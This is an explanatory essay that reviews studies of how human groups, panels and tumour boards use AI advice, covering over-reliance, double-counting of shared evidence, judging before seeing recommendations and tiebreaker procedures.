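Teams may like using AI as a tiebreaker partly because nobody has to give in to a colleague. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making*, by Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, examines the role of a preference for neutrality when consumers choose together between an algorithm and a person as their recommender. However, choosing a recommender is different from deciding whether to follow its advice.

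In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave an AI an official vote in group decisions. Each of ten groups had two English teachers and the AI, and ranked three student essays. Each member proposed a ranking, the group discussed the differences, and then the members voted separately and the majority decided. When the teachers disagreed, the AI's vote could decide the result. A trained model produced the AI's scores and explanations, while a hidden human operator controlled when the AI spoke.

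The teachers thought the AI could make decisions more objective, but it remained a secondary member of the group because it could not follow the discussion or build on what they said. An equal vote evidently doesn't give an AI equal influence. In the reoffending experiment, COMPAS had no vote but still determined the outcome of some cases. The teacher study is exploratory and does not show whether the AI led the teachers into mistakes.

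### Groups solving logic puzzles

Natali and colleagues got a more favourable result for groups. In their study, master's students solved 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles in person. Twenty-two worked alone, and the others in groups of four. The paper reports six groups, although its statistics fit seven. The AI was a mock chatbot that gave 13 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, each with an explanation. The first nine answers were all correct so that participants would trust it.

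Everyone first had a minute to answer each puzzle privately. People working alone then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to decide on a final one. "AI-first" groups saw the AI's answer and then discussed the puzzle for two minutes. "Group-first" groups discussed it for a minute and gave a joint answer, then saw the AI's answer and had one more minute to reconsider.

People working alone ended up right on 69% of the puzzles, about the same as the AI's 68%. AI-first groups were right on 79% and group-first groups on 75%, but with so few groups, neither result was significantly better than the AI's. Groups also showed significantly less automation bias than people working alone, which the researchers measured as giving up a correct first answer for a wrong one from the AI. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in the opposite error, sticking with a wrong first answer when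 the AI was right.

With six wrong answers and six or seven groups, the AI could have misled a group on about 40 occasions. The measure counts fewer than that because it leaves out puzzles on which the group started out wrong. It also favors groups. For the AI-first groups, the researchers calculated a first answer by combining the members' private answers, weighted by confidence. When that combined answer is correct, several members usually hold it, so the AI has to persuade more than one person. This is an advantage of working in a group, but it depends on enough members being right at the start.

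The timing of the advice also seemed to matter. Groups that agreed on an answer before seeing the AI's advice abandoned fewer correct answers because of it than groups that saw the advice first, but they also rejected more good advice. Natali and colleagues suspect that once a group has agreed on an answer, its members unite to defend it.

AI-first groups had two minutes to examine the AI's answer and group-first groups had one, so it's unclear whether the order or the extra minute caused the difference between them. Every member of the AI-first groups had also already answered privately, so those groups weren't strictly AI-first.

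The group-first results count against the paper's conclusion that deliberation with peers improves performance the most. These groups' combined private answers contained 38 errors. Discussion reduced the number to 32, and seeing the AI's answers, with another minute to talk, reduced it to 19.

### Quiz teams with two AI advisers

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, expert teams did much better than either their individual members or their AIs. The study followed 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, through two tournaments. When a team could consult AI on a question, it first agreed on its own answer. It then saw an answer, a confidence score and a short explanation from each of two AI systems it had picked before the game, and gave a final answer.

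The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the two AIs at random would have given 59.4% accuracy, and always choosing the better one, which requires hindsight, would have given 77.6%. No one played alone, so the study can't show whether teams handled the advice better than individuals would have.

Teams rarely gave up a correct first answer because of the AIs (1.7% of the time), and when a team started out wrong and an AI was right, the team rarely failed to adopt the AI's answer (3.9%). But on about half of the questions, teams had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it. They then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and that answer was correct in only 73.4% of these cases. The 1.7% figure excludes most of the resulting errors. In a quiz, a team with no idea of the answer loses nothing by going with the AI's, but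 a claims panel in the same position should look for more information.

Teams that were better at answering questions were not consistently better at using the AIs. Teams of middling ability were best at balancing accepting good advice with rejecting bad advice, while one of the strongest ignored too much good advice and one of the weakest took too much bad advice. With only nine teams, this could easily be chance, and on another measure in the same paper, the stronger players were better at judging the AIs. Practice probably helped. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. Quiz players quickly find out whether an answer was right, but people who assess defendants or disability claims usually do not.

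The AIs did more harm by agreeing with a team's mistake than by contradicting its correct answer. In 31 cases, a team started with a wrong answer, one AI agreed with it, and the other gave the right answer. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%). When no AI agreed with them, they kept a wrong answer only 2% of the time. A second AI adviser can therefore make it harder for a team to notice its own error.

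The evidence is less clear on what happens when both AIs give the same wrong answer. The paper's main text reports that over-reliance then rises above 10%, but its detailed breakdown does not support this. In the 421 cases where the AIs agreed and the team had started out right, no team switched to a wrong answer. The figure above 10% seems to come from 62 cases in which neither AI supported the team's correct answer, and teams abandoned that answer in eight of them (12.9%). The AIs had probably agreed on the correct answer in most of the 421 cases, so the absence of switches is weak evidence that teams resist shared errors. Such errors are a real possibility because several of the AI systems used the same underlying models.

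Experiments on individuals provide limited evidence about group decisions. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* found that people took account of a majority's accuracy in much the same way whether the advisers were humans or AIs. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that adding AI advisers did not consistently make people rely on them more. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks, and five advisers brought no further benefit. Both studies suggest that people don't simply defer to a larger number of advisers, but neither shows how a group whose members can talk to each other would react to several AIs making the same mistake.

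### Why the results differ

| | Reoffending | Logic puzzles | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Anonymous online workers | Master's students, in person | Experienced quiz players |
| People per group | 2 or 3 | 4 | Up to 3 |
| AI accuracy | 57% | 68% | 59% on average |
| Human accuracy without AI | 48% (individuals in a pilot) | 50% to 58% | 43% |
| Own answer before seeing the AI's | No | Yes | Yes |
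| Final accuracy of groups | 58% | 75% to 79% | 82% |

The results conflict partly because the studies use different denominators. The puzzle and quiz studies leave out errors that people would have made without the AI, while the reoffending experiment includes them. Nobody recorded first answers in that experiment, so its results cannot be recalculated on the same basis.

The type of task probably matters more, because it is easier to show others that a puzzle or quiz answer is right than that a prediction about a defendant is. In the pilot, people's predictions were slightly less accurate than a coin toss, and on 80% of the cases at least a fifth of people disagreed with the majority. Groups will often split on such cases and have no argument that can settle the disagreement.

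Combining opinions doesn't help much there either. If three people are each right 47.5% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right only about 46% of the time. But on a puzzle with four options, members who are wrong can split among three answers, so the correct answer may be the most popular even when only half the members choose it.

All three studies required groups to agree on one answer, so that requirement can't by itself explain the difference. It may still have mattered more in the reoffending experiment, where nearly half the groups were pairs and so couldn't settle a disagreement by majority. The AI's accuracy is not an obvious explanation either. The puzzle AI was right more often than COMPAS and got its first nine answers right, which should have made its later mistakes more tempting, but groups in that study resisted them better than individuals did.

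Knowing one's teammates might also matter. Strangers who meet once, under animal avatars and with 40 cents at stake, have little reason to argue for long, whereas quiz teammates play a whole tournament together and want to win. Distance alone may not matter much, since online quiz teams did not differ significantly from in-person teams in accuracy or in how often they changed their answers. But these studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of familiarity. To do that, an experiment would have to give strangers and colleagues the same cases and the same AI.

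A disability claims panel faces both kinds of task. The officials may need to check whether the file contains a specialist's letter, which is a matter of fact, and anyone who finds the letter can show it to the others. They may also need to judge whether a claimant's pain rules out office work. That is closer to predicting a crime, and three conscientious officials may disagree with no way to settle the question. If all three have to sign, they can easily reach agreement by accepting the AI's recommendation.

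The agency can prevent this by deciding in advance what happens when officials disagree. For example, it could require them to review the evidence again or ask the claimant's doctor for more evidence, or it could use a system that generates arguments against the recommendation. It should also record how each official would vote before the discussion starts. It could then count how many split votes end with the group choosing the AI's answer, a figure missing from the reoffending experiment.

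## Keeping judgements independent before the team agrees

Agreement is strong evidence only when the parties could easily have made different mistakes. Suppose an official on the claims panel reads a specialist's letter and concludes that the claim is valid. The AI has processed the same letter and recommends approval, which makes the official more confident. If the letter is out of date, the official and the AI are both wrong for the same reason.

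An official who is 80% sure of a conclusion after reading a letter puts the odds at 4 to 1. If the AI reached the same conclusion from separate evidence of equal strength, the official could multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the AI used only the same letter, the right figure is still 80%. An official who moves to 94% anyway has counted the letter twice, a mistake called correlation neglect. The error grows as more opinions are counted. If three officials and an AI each reach 80% from the same letter and the panel treats their opinions as independent, the odds come to 256 to 1, and the panel is 99.6% sure of something that has a one in five chance of being wrong.

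### A model of double-counting

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a study from MIT, worked out when this mistake makes a person with an AI less accurate than the same person alone. In their model, the person and the AI each hold a number of small, noisy pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person adds up the two bodies of evidence and goes with the total. Someone who ignores the overlap, and gives the AI's evidence full weight, is right with probability Φ(*r*), where

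*r* = (*H* + *A*) / √(2(*H* + *A* + 2*A*λ)).

*H* and *A* measure how informative the person's and the AI's evidence is. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns *r* into a probability. The term 2*A*λ is the penalty for double-counting.

For example, suppose an official uses ten equally useful pieces of evidence and, working alone, is right 80% of the time (*H* = 1.42). The AI uses five such pieces and is right 72% of the time (*A* = 0.71).

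| Pieces of the AI's evidence that the official already has | Official's accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 84.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 82.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 79.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 78.8% |

The same AI can therefore help or hurt, depending on how much of its evidence is new. If the official distrusts the AI somewhat and gives it half weight, accuracy rises from 78.8% to 79.5% with complete overlap but falls from 84.9% to 83.9% with no overlap.

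The loss of accuracy is small even in the worst case, because double-counting only changes the decision when the evidence is finely balanced. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a copy of MIT's press release, overstates the loss by reporting that a team with high overlap will do worse than either the person or the AI alone. In the example, the official with complete overlap does worse than before but still better than the AI. False confidence is probably the bigger problem for a panel, since officials who are 99.6% sure won't ask the claimant's doctor for more evidence.

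Kong and colleagues also applied the model to data from an earlier experiment but did not find the harm it predicts. The data covered 315 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. They gave the AI only about 28% of the weight that the model's ideal reasoner would, and the data ruled out the possibility that they ignored overlap completely.

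The study was a weak test of double-counting, however, because Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. For people who trust the AI as little as these participants did, the model predicts harm only when the overlap exceeds about 86%. An official and an AI that read the same claimant's file could come much closer to that level than quiz-takers do, particularly if the official reads an AI-written summary of the file. The participants also worked alone, so the study does not show whether a panel would notice that its members were all relying on one letter. A panel could check this with little effort by having each official write down which documents decided the question for them, though people don't always know what persuaded them.

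### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common safeguard is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. This requires them to look at the evidence themselves and prevents the AI from influencing their first reading of it.

Independent first judgements can also preserve doubts that would otherwise disappear. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked difficult questions that participants could decline to answer, and chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the advice available, participants almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes helped, but participants still declined far less often than those without AI.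 An official's first judgement should therefore include the option "undecided", because a form that allows only "approve" or "refuse" hides an official's doubts from the other members.

But people may not stick to a correct judgement, even after recording it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each worked alone and classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had set it to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound, as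 a further sign that something was wrong.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others classified each sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the physicians who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate in the last block (65%) than those who judged first (52%).

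The AI was always wrong in that block, so these figures directly measure over-reliance, which was 48% for those who judged first and 35% for the others. The 13-point gap could still be due to chance. With 24 people in each group, the published averages and spreads give a *t* of about 1.75, just short of significance, although the groups' patterns over all four blocks did differ significantly. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that judging first reduces over-reliance on a failing AI, though it is too small to show an increase.

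The physicians who judged first classified heart sounds about as accurately throughout the experiment before seeing the AI's answer, so the decline came from giving up correct answers. Their confidence in those first answers still fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system doubted themselves instead of the system. Comparing answers with other physicians might have prevented this, because three physicians who found that they had all privately disagreed with the AI would have had good reason to suspect it. However, the experiment tested only individuals.

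Only six of the 48 mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Feedback may not solve this. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed physicians fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians saw how each patient responded but struggled to learn from this that the labels were wrong.

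A record of physicians' first judgements could reveal a decline in the AI's accuracy even when the physicians don't notice it. If physicians are right 75% of the time on their own, their first answers would match those of a 90% accurate AI in about 70% of cases, assuming independent errors. If all the AI's answers were wrong, the match would fall to 25%. A hospital could set an alarm for such a drop. This use might justify recording first judgements even if doing so doesn't improve diagnoses.

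The procedure takes time, because people have to assess every case in full and then review it. It can also make them reject good advice, because people who have settled on an answer tend to defend it, as the logic-puzzle study found for groups. This reduces accuracy most when the AI is good. In the data that Kong and colleagues used, people who had answered first followed GPT-4o on 70% of the questions where the two disagreed. A simple rule that picked the answer more likely to be right would have followed GPT-4o on 92% of them and raised people's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The same kind of rule would have made people with the weaker Llama model 1.4 points less accurate, apparently because they could judge the model's reasoning, which the rule could not take into account.

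### Keeping the AI's answer out of sight

If people handle AI advice badly even after judging for themselves, an agency can stop showing them the advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which one person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their shared answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie, so the AI's answer stands unless two people independently contradict it.

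The researchers compared this separate procedure with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements on skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfakes, rearrests and other yes-or-no questions. It was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and about 4.5 points more accurate overall. People who received advice seemed too attached to their own answers. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. A tiebreaker, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of such cases.

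Tiebreakers were also more likely than people who received advice to side with the AI when it was wrong. Tiebreakers rejected its wrong answers 47% of the time, whereas people who disagreed with the AI's advice kept their own correct answers 80% of the time. The separate procedure was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

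So the procedure improves decisions but weakens oversight. At those rates, people using it reject about eight fewer correct recommendations in every 100 cases, but accept nearly three more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, ordinary advice is better. In cancer diagnosis, a missed tumour can be far worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so an agency would also need to know which kind of error the AI makes.

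Shared evidence also reduces the benefit. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of claims and each official on 80%. If their errors are independent, the procedure is right on 92.8% of claims, and 36% of the AI's errors get through. Now suppose the claims that mislead the AI also tend to mislead people, so each official is right on only half of the claims the AI gets wrong, but still on 80% overall. Then 75% of the AI's errors get through, and the procedure is right on 90% of claims, the same as the AI alone. The agency would be paying people to read every claim, and a second person to read a fifth of them, with no gain in accuracy.

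Tiebreakers had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so 100 cases would take 122 to 149 human judgements, compared with 200 if two people read every case. The hardest cases go to the tiebreakers, and Berger and colleagues recommend using the most skilled people for that role. In five datasets that allowed comparison by skill level, weak performers gained 17 points over AI advice when a strong performer broke the ties. With a weak tiebreaker, people at every skill level did slightly worse than with advice. The procedure also failed on fake hotel reviews, where advice with an explanation beat it in three of seven comparisons. People could spot the fakes only 51% of the time, so tiebreakers were mostly guessing and could not help.

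Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had given separately for other research, so no pair in this study worked together. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was in dispute, and might guess which answer came from the AI. A first reader who knew that a colleague would settle disagreements might read less carefully, as the partners in Berlin did. Breast-screening programmes that blind their first readers to the AI's result offer a test in working conditions.

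### Asking for a second opinion

An official who has seen the AI's recommendation can also ask what a colleague thinks. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which online workers decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each worker decided alone but saw an AI's answer and, in some conditions, another person's.

When a second opinion always appeared, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its correct ones, especially if the second opinion often disagreed with the AI. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but they took longer and became more confident in their correct decisions. In an experiment with 516 people, it made no difference whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

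This is to be expected when the AI is right much more often than it is wrong, because most objections are then likely to be mistaken, as with the claims panel's overrides. An official who gives in to every objection can therefore do worse than one who never asks.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues therefore let some participants decide when to ask for a second opinion, while a control group never saw one. Across everyone who had the option, the results were much as before, except that decisions no longer took extra time. Those who asked at least once seemed to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. This evidence is weaker than the rest because people chose whether to ask, and those who asked may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers compared them with similar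 people who did not have the option, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Officials who ask for a second opinion only when in doubt won't ask for one when they confidently agree with a wrong recommendation. An agency could also get second opinions on a random sample of cases where officials confidently agreed with the AI, without showing the second official either the AI's answer or the first official's.

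### An AI that argues the other side

Asking for opinions helps little if people won't give them honestly. A junior official who doubts a recommendation may keep quiet once two senior colleagues have accepted it. Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured option, but colleagues may see the objections as insincere or hold them against the person who makes them.

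Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, designed a chat system in which a language model raises objections to the group's view. A member who disagrees with the group can message the model privately. The model rewords the objection and posts it as its own, so that nobody knows who raised it. If no one has sent an objection, the model summarises what the group seems to think and then writes its own counterargument. It posts after about every eight messages from people, and another component stops it from repeating itself.

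Lee and colleagues describe the design but do not report testing whether groups decide better with it. They point out that the fixed timing may not suit the conversation and that the system may amplify unchecked objections. On a panel of three, anonymity would also be weak, since two members who agree can easily guess who had objected.

Mixing real and generated objections can also mislead the panel. An objection from a colleague who has found a discrepancy in the file is evidence, whereas a counterargument that the model is scheduled to produce is little indication that the recommendation is wrong. Members who can't tell the two apart may learn to ignore both, or may give in to a generated argument against a correct recommendation. A panel could limit this by requiring every objection to cite something in the file that the others can check. Collecting private judgements before the discussion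 would be a simpler way to protect the junior official, provided that someone reads them out without names.

### Several AI advisers

Adding more AIs is cheaper than adding people, but the AIs can appear to offer independent support when they don't. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba asked people working alone to make 50 predictions each about strangers' incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date. Participants answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time. The results below are for panels of three AIs, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from that of the panel's majority.

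| | All three AIs agree | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority right: participant switches to its answer** | | |
| Income | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% |
| **Majority wrong: participant keeps the correct answer** | | |
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

When the AIs were unanimous, people gave up correct answers much more often. A single dissenting AI made them more likely to keep their own answers, but they also rejected more good advice. With five AIs, one dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task, while the drop on the income task was not significant. When the five split three to two, people became less confident in two of the three tasks, and the advice no longer improved their accuracy in any of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion,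 and some participants said that disagreement between the AIs confused them.

Part of this behaviour is sensible. If five AIs are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a unanimous answer is right about 99% of the time, a four-to-one majority 93% and a three-to-two majority only 70%. People should follow unanimous advice more readily and expect little help from a near-even split. In the experiment, unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants, so following them was usually the better choice.

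However, these AIs were not independent. All of them were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the researchers had trained them on the same 500 cases. A unanimous answer was therefore less than 99% likely to be right. The researchers also did not control when the AIs disagreed. The AIs presumably split more often on hard cases, so some of the apparent effect of dissent may come from the difficulty of the cases. An experiment that added or removed a dissenter on the same case would separate the effect of dissent from that of difficulty.

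An agency that runs one model five times, or buys five products built on the same model, could get five answers that agree but are barely more reliable than one. Using an AI to help people check another AI carries a similar risk. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers, some of them with an AI assistant. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without an assistant and 61.7% or 64.5% with one, depending on the assistant. But when the AI was wrong, people caught 36.7% of the mistakes alone and 20.6% with an assistant.

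A second adviser is more useful if it has different evidence from the first. Kong and colleagues recommend training AI systems to supply what their users are likely to miss, even if that makes the systems no more accurate on their own. A benefits agency could do something similar without any training by giving one adviser the medical file and another the claimant's work history. If both recommended the same decision, an outdated letter in the medical file could not by itself explain the agreement.

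## Specialist teams whose members hold different information

The groups in the reoffending experiment all read the same eight facts about each defendant, so no member could bring new evidence to the discussion. In specialist teams, members hold different information. On a tumour board, for example, the radiologist has studied the scans, the pathologist has examined the tissue and the surgeon has met the patient. Together they can make a better decision than any of them could alone, but only if they share what they know.

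Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile. Each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts make the wrong option look best, and members can identify the right one only by combining their unshared facts. Groups often fail to do this. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* that members tend to talk about facts they all know, and often compare their preferences and settle on an option before the unshared facts have come up.

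### Three specialists and an AI

Suppose a tumour board has to choose between operating at once and giving chemotherapy first. All three specialists know that the tumour is small and the patient is otherwise healthy, which both favour operating. Each specialist also knows one thing that favours chemotherapy first. The radiologist has seen suspicious lymph nodes on the latest scan, the pathologist has found an aggressive type of cancer that usually shrinks with chemotherapy, and the surgeon has felt that the tumour is stuck to the tissue around it. If every fact counts equally, each specialist has two reasons to operate and one to give chemotherapy first, so all three arrive in favour of operating, even though together they have three reasons to give chemotherapy first and only two to operate.

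The board might also use an AI that has read the referral letter, which contains the two shared facts, and some old records from another hospital, where a blood test suggests that the cancer may have spread. Like the board members, the AI has two reasons to operate and one to wait, so it recommends operating. If the board asks only for a recommendation, it gets what looks like a fourth vote for the wrong option, and it learns of the fourth reason to wait only if it asks for everything the AI found. Even then, nobody in the room can confirm the blood test from memory.

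### Choosing a pilot

Zercher and colleagues tested both a fully informed AI and a partly informed one. Their 215 participants, all students, worked in 81 teams. Each team acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. But each team member learned only six attributes per candidate. Gamma looked worst on these, with three good and three bad, while the others each had four good and two bad.

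Members had ten minutes to memorise their facts and then up to half an hour to talk face to face. Some teams could also question a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. These teams knew that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

| | People only | People and a fully informed AI | People and a partly informed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 3 people | 3 people and the AI | 2 people and the AI, which had the third person's facts |
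| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| AI's recommendation | None | Gamma | A wrong candidate |
| Share of unshared facts that came up | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so only the fully informed AI clearly helped. Some of that help may have come from the AI having the complete list of attributes, since participants could recall only two or three of the six they had studied for each candidate. The experiment had no group of people with a printed list, which would have shown how much of the improvement required an AI.

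Teams also had to ask for the information. Of the 22 teams that got the fully informed chatbot to list all its information, 18 chose Gamma, compared with one of the other six. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* warns that hospital clinicians may likewise never receive information an AI has if they don't know to ask for it.

Before the discussion, 27% of the people in the teams with a chatbot preferred Gamma, the candidate the chatbot recommended. Almost as many preferred Gamma as preferred the most popular candidate (29%). This contradicts the University of Mannheim's summary of the experiment, *AI as a Team Member* (2026), which says the chatbot consistently recommended the candidate that people had rejected most strongly. Often, at least one team member already agreed with the chatbot. A team whose members all initially prefer the wrong candidate might be harder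 to persuade.

The bigger gap for oversight is that nobody tested whether teams would notice if an AI with all the facts recommended the wrong candidate. The fully informed chatbot was always right, so a team that followed it blindly would have scored 100%.

### Why teams discounted what the AI knew

Teams accepted the partly informed AI's wrong recommendation in 9 of 22 cases, an over-reliance rate of 41%. They rejected the fully informed AI's correct recommendation in 5 of 24 cases, an under-reliance rate of 21%. So they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, or at least a well-informed adviser from a poorly informed one.

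Rejecting bad advice did not ensure a correct choice, however, because three other candidates remained. Thirteen teams rejected the partly informed AI's recommendation, and at least five of them chose another wrong candidate. In all eight teams that chose Gamma, at least one member had preferred Gamma from the start.

The chatbot's facts were all true but its recommendation was wrong, so teams would have done best to use the facts and ignore the recommendation. They discussed facts held only by the chatbot more than facts held by only one person, but rarely changed their minds as a result.

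Zercher and colleagues attribute this to a lack of social validation. People trust a fact more once somebody else confirms it. Each fact the fully informed AI gave was also known to at least one team member, who could confirm it. The partly informed AI had eight facts that nobody else had seen. In the videos, teams seemed more surprised by these than by facts that only one colleague knew, and on questionnaires they rated this AI as less trustworthy (3.2 out of 5, against 3.5).

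This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from other causes. The partly informed AI also gave a bad recommendation, which could have lowered trust by itself, and its teams had one fewer person. The two people on each of those teams could have identified Gamma as the best option without the chatbot if they had pooled everything they had read. Gamma had five good and three bad attributes, while the other options had four of each. Poor memory and a reluctance to give up first preferences would explain much of the failure without any special distrust of AI.

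Teams also have good reason to doubt facts that nobody can confirm, since chatbots sometimes make things up. A tumour board can open the original report of the blood test, which is better than asking whether a colleague remembers it. Zercher and colleagues recommend checking AI information against original sources. To make this possible, the AI would need to show where each fact came from, and someone would need time to check.

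Another option is an AI that has no information about the case and only helps people share what they know. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this on groups of three strangers who met once over text, and found that it can improve their performance on a hidden-profile task. Such a facilitator gives no recommendation for the group to over-rely on. The experiment doesn't show how it would work among colleagues who know each other well.

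### How often an AI agrees with a tumour board

Most research on AI and tumour boards addresses the simpler question of whether an AI and a board recommend the same treatment when they judge a case separately. In *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, Dogan, Bartin and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT written summaries of 100 patients whom a board at a Turkish hospital was also discussing. They reported 76.4% agreement between ChatGPT and the board.

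The real agreement was higher. Their detailed results show the same decision for 84 of the 100 patients. The 76.4% is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the matches expected by chance, here about 32%:

κ = (0.84 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.76

*AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026), a review of 29 studies, appears to repeat the mistake. It reports agreement of 62% to 76%, and the upper figure appears to be this kappa.

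Agreement also depends on how finely researchers divide the options. *Stage II colon cancer* (Birsin, Jeral and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT's answers with a board's decisions for 179 patients. They agreed for 70.4% of patients when the options were no chemotherapy, milder chemotherapy or stronger chemotherapy, and for 91.1% when the only choice was whether to give chemotherapy. *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team* found 95.2% agreement for 125 patients with pancreatic cancer, but it compared broad types of treatment, which the stage of the disease largely determines.

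Even perfect agreement with a board would not show that the AI was right, because boards disagree with each other. *Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations* presented the same imaginary patients to cancer centres in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. For one patient with stage II colon cancer and an added risk factor, about a third of the centres chose no chemotherapy, 28% chose milder chemotherapy and 39% chose stronger chemotherapy. Two centres picked at random would agree on this patient about a third of the time, so an AI's score would depend heavily on which board the researchers used.

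The AI and the board can also depart from guidelines in the same cases. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, compared both with German treatment guidelines in 30 cases. GPT-5.4 and the board each followed the guidelines in 21 cases, and in five cases both departed from them. We would expect about three such cases if their departures were unrelated. Thirty cases are too few to measure the overlap well, and a board may have good reasons to depart from a guideline. But the result fits the idea that the same patients are hard for both. If so, agreement between the AI and the board is least reassuring in the cases where the board most needs help.

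Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because the AI usually has only the information someone wrote down for it. *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* examined 12 mismatches and traced three of them to incomplete information in the referral, so the specialists may have known more than the AI in those cases. In the example of the three specialists, the AI would have agreed with each of them before they talked and disagreed with the board after they shared what they knew.

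Above all, these studies don't show how advice affects a board. Dogan's board never saw ChatGPT's answers, so the 84% agreement rate doesn't show how many of the 16 differing recommendations it would have adopted if it had.

### Showing the advice to a real board

Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, showed AI advice to a working board at a hospital in Mainz, Germany. The board discussed 17 patients as usual and decided on each, then saw recommendations from two small language models that ran on an ordinary laptop. The board changed one decision, adding an examination because a model had flagged an incidental finding on a scan that nobody had followed up.

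The useful contribution was therefore a fact that the members could check, not a choice of treatment. Members also judged that the advice could harm the patient in 27% of their ratings of one model and 17% of their ratings of the other. The board adopted none of that advice, which is reassuring, but the procedure made over-reliance unlikely. The ethics committee had required the board to decide before seeing the advice, and allowed changes only where a model raised something that the board had overlooked or misjudged. A board that read the advice before its discussion might behave quite differently, for example by spending the meeting debating whether the AI was right instead of discussing what each member knew.

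### Speaking up in intensive care

Sharing a fact can be harder when it contradicts a colleague. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (*Human-AI teaming*, 2023) observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses in 45 teams of four, each treating a mannequin that simulated a critically ill patient. The AI was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing, and staff consulted it by searching through the data on its screen. The researchers recorded each time someone consulted the ventilator, questioned a colleague, suggested a diagnosis or voiced a doubt. Two doctors scored the treatment.

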